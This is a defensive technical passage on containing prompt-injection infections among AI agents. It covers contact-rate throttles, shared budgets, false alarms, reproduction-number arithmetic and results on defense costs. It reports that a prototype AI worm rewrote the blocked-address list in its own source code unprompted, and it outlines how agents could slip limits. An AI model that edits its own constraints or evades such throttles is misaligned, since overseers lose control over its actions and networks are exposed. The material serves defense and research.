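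#### Keeping the throttle out of the agent's reach

An agent can ignore a limit written into its instructions, and if it has access to its own software, it may be able to remove a limit written there. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, the prototype worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* found a list of blocked addresses in its own source code and rewrote the list without being told to.

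The Toronto prototype stayed inside the test network because the researchers enforced its main limits from outside the virtual machines it ran on. Their rule was that containment must be enforced from somewhere the agent cannot change. A contact throttle could run on the mail server, the message service or the gateway that handles tool calls. A company that provides models can also limit how often an agent calls them, but this would not have affected the prototype, which ran its model on machines it had taken over.

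### One budget for each task

If each helper that an agent creates gets its own budget, delegation multiplies the number of new contacts available. A worker with a budget of six new contacts a day that creates 20 helpers has 126 a day between itself and its helpers. If each helper creates 20 more, there are 421 agents with 2,526 new contacts a day between them. Every agent stays within its limit, so no queue fills.

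All agents created for one task should share a single limit on contacts outside the task. Cisco's appliance applies the same principle to email. It can receive messages through several entry points, but they all check one counter per sender, so a sender can't get around the limit by spreading messages among them. For agents, the count should also carry over between tasks started by the same account or person. Otherwise an agent could escape the limit by starting a new task.

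The number of helpers needs a separate cap, because ordinary delegation would soon use up the shared budget. Because helpers can exchange messages freely, the operator should isolate all of the task's agents if one turns out to be infected.

One busy or infected helper could use up the common budget and leave the others waiting. The operator can reduce that risk by reserving one or two contacts for each helper that needs them and sharing the rest.

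The right budget also depends on the task. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of the security of agents that use web browsers, suggests estimating a task's complexity from the user's original instruction and basing the agent's quota of actions on that estimate. It warns that strict limits can interfere with legitimate work, especially exploratory or multi-step tasks. The same approach could set a contact budget. The estimate should be made before the agent reads any outside content, so that injected instructions cannot increase the budget.

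### False alarms

As with the email worm filter, most of a throttle's alarms will be false when infections are rare. In a network of 10,000 agents, three of them infected, a throttle that flags 1% of clean agents each day raises about 100 false alarms. If it also flags all three infected agents, only 3 of 103 alarms, or about 3%, are real. At 15 minutes per review, checking them all takes about 26 hours of work a day.

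Isolating every flagged agent automatically would be worse. If false alarms were random, each clean agent would have a 26% chance of being isolated at least once in 30 days. In practice, they would probably hit agents with many contacts repeatedly. If the 100 agents flagged each day were coordinators with 40 workers each, isolating them would disrupt the work of 4,000 agents.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a behavior test clears 95% of the clean agents that the throttle flags and detects 90% of the infected ones. The daily total falls to about five false alarms and 2.7 real ones, so about a third of the remaining alarms are real. The gain depends on the second check measuring something different from the throttle, because a test for unusually high message volume would flag the same coordinators again.

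Reviewers can also use the logs to decide which alarms to check first. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a defense for teams of agents, relies on the fact that every infected agent lies on a communication path from an attacking one. If 12 flagged agents all recently read the same document, reviewers should check them before 12 with no recent source in common. This works only if the logs cover shared stores, and it helps less in a closely connected network, where almost every agent may lie on some path from the source.

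Another option is to look for unusual combinations of familiar recipients. *Detecting Viral Propagations Using Email Behaviour* describes a detector that used both a user's sending rate and the groups of people the user normally emailed together. In tests on real email from 15 users with simulated viral messages added, it generally caught close to 99% of the viral messages. An agent version might detect a worker sending the same request to familiar contacts from three unrelated projects, which a count of new recipients would miss. It would not detect an injection in a single ordinary reply.

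The email detector wrongly flagged 0.38% of messages with attachments. If each of the 10,000 agents sent 20 such messages a day, that rate would produce 760 false alarms a day, while wrongly flagging 1% of the agents would affect 100 of them. An operator comparing detectors needs to know whether an error rate applies to each message, each agent or each day.

### How much a limit can achieve

To end an outbreak with an R of 2.5, an operator has to reduce transmission by more than 60%, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. A throttle can affect only the part that runs through new contacts:

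R with throttle = R without throttle × (1 − share through new contacts × share of those contacts stopped)

If R starts at 2.5 and 70% of transmission runs through known contacts and shared stores, stopping every new contact removes the other 30% and lowers R to 1.75. The table shows the result for other shares with the same starting R.

| Share of transmission through new contacts | R if the throttle stops all of it | R if the throttle stops 80% of it |
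| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.75 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.7 |

An operator can estimate this share by tracing infections in tests and recording whether each came through a new contact, a familiar contact or a store. If the network has several roles, reducing the matching entries in the next-generation matrix and recalculating R is more accurate, because the same limit can affect workers and coordinators very differently.

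The formula assumes that the remaining routes stay the same. An infected agent whose messages to strangers are queued may write more to agents it knows, which would make R higher than the value in the table.

A throttle that can't end an outbreak alone may still be worth combining with other measures. In the 30% case, cleaning infected agents and stores twice as fast would reduce R from 2.5 to 1.25 without a throttle, so the outbreak would continue. With a throttle that stopped all new contacts, the same cleanup would reduce R from 1.75 to about 0.88, and the outbreak would die out. Limiting how many agents can read each stored item could also bring R below 1 when combined with the throttle.

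Slowing an outbreak also gives people time to respond. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case, each case causes new ones a day later, and uninfected agents remain plentiful. On day ten, there would be about 9,500 new cases with an R of 2.5, but about 270 if a throttle lowered R to 1.75. The throttle would prevent 97% of that day's cases, although the outbreak would still be growing. The benefit lasts only if somebody uses the extra time to find the source.

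#### When the spread is already slow

A throttle helps less against an infection that spreads slowly even without one. The Toronto prototype, which infects machines rather than other agents' contexts, is an example. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 of them and reached 5.1 generations.

That is about one new machine every eight hours across all its copies, far slower than Slammer. At the Hewlett-Packard setting of one new machine a second, a single copy could contact every other machine on the network in about half a minute. Even a limit of one new machine a day might not contain such a worm. If every contact led to an infection, the number of infected machines would double daily and pass 20 on the fifth day. In practice many contacts would fail, so such a strict limit would probably slow the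 worm, but few networks could do their normal work under it.

The experiment can't show how fast the prototype would spread elsewhere, because every machine had at least one weakness and none had active defenses. The worm may have made many connection attempts despite infecting machines slowly, because it scanned the network for targets. Help Net Security reports that network monitoring can detect this prototype's behavior, though later worms may hide better. It also reports that dividing a network into segments, and checking every request for access, can substantially contain the spread. Segments limit which machines a worm can reach, so they help even when it spreads slowly.

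A slow agent infection would pose the same problem, because a prompt injection that spread to one new agent a week would stay within any workable limit on new contacts. Such a limit also does nothing to stop an infected agent from doing serious harm with a single action.

### What defenses cost in cooperation

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for the loss of efficiency and performance that can come with stronger controls on how agents work together. Peigné and colleagues measured one form of it in their simulated laboratory. They gave the manager agent a normal research task, then sent a malicious instruction to another agent and checked whether the team carried out a dangerous action. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defense, using five OpenAI models that are now long outdated.

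Two of the defenses were safety instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to work against the spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having received a malicious request and refused it. In one of them, the agent also remembered warning others. In a separate test, the researchers sent agents unusual but harmless requests and recorded how often the agents complied.

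| Defense | Simulations without the dangerous action | Harmless requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions reduced the likelihood of the dangerous action by about 11 percentage points, but they also reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 26 to 35 points. On average, the vaccines did not measurably reduce acceptance of harmless requests, and the active vaccine gave the best protection.

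The averages combine models with very different results. With active instructions, one version of GPT-4o avoided the dangerous action in every simulation but accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on both measures, and its share of safe simulations fell from 86.1% to 66.7%. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks with one goal, and that accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of how well agents collaborate.

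Other defenses have different drawbacks. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) criticizes earlier methods that fight an infectious attack by spreading a more contagious "cure", because these methods make the agents' responses more alike.

A throttle should not make an agent more suspicious, so its drawbacks will mostly be delays, timeouts and reviews. Delays matter most when an agent has to make contacts in sequence. A task that needs three new contacts, each delayed by two hours, finishes six hours late if the agent must make them one after another, but only two hours late if it can make them all at once. The average delay per message is the same in both cases, so operators should measure how long whole tasks take and how many fail.

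They should also measure how much the throttle protects their own network and how much it slows tasks. *Architecture matters for multi-agent security* describes experiments that varied agents' roles, connections and memory across six models. The pattern of connections that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another, and a system's performance did not predict its security. To test the throttle, they can run the harmless marker instruction and a set of ordinary tasks in an isolated copy of the network, with the throttle on and off. If R barely changes but tasks take much longer, the instruction is probably spreading mostly through familiar contacts or stores, and tightening the budget further will add delay without much protection.
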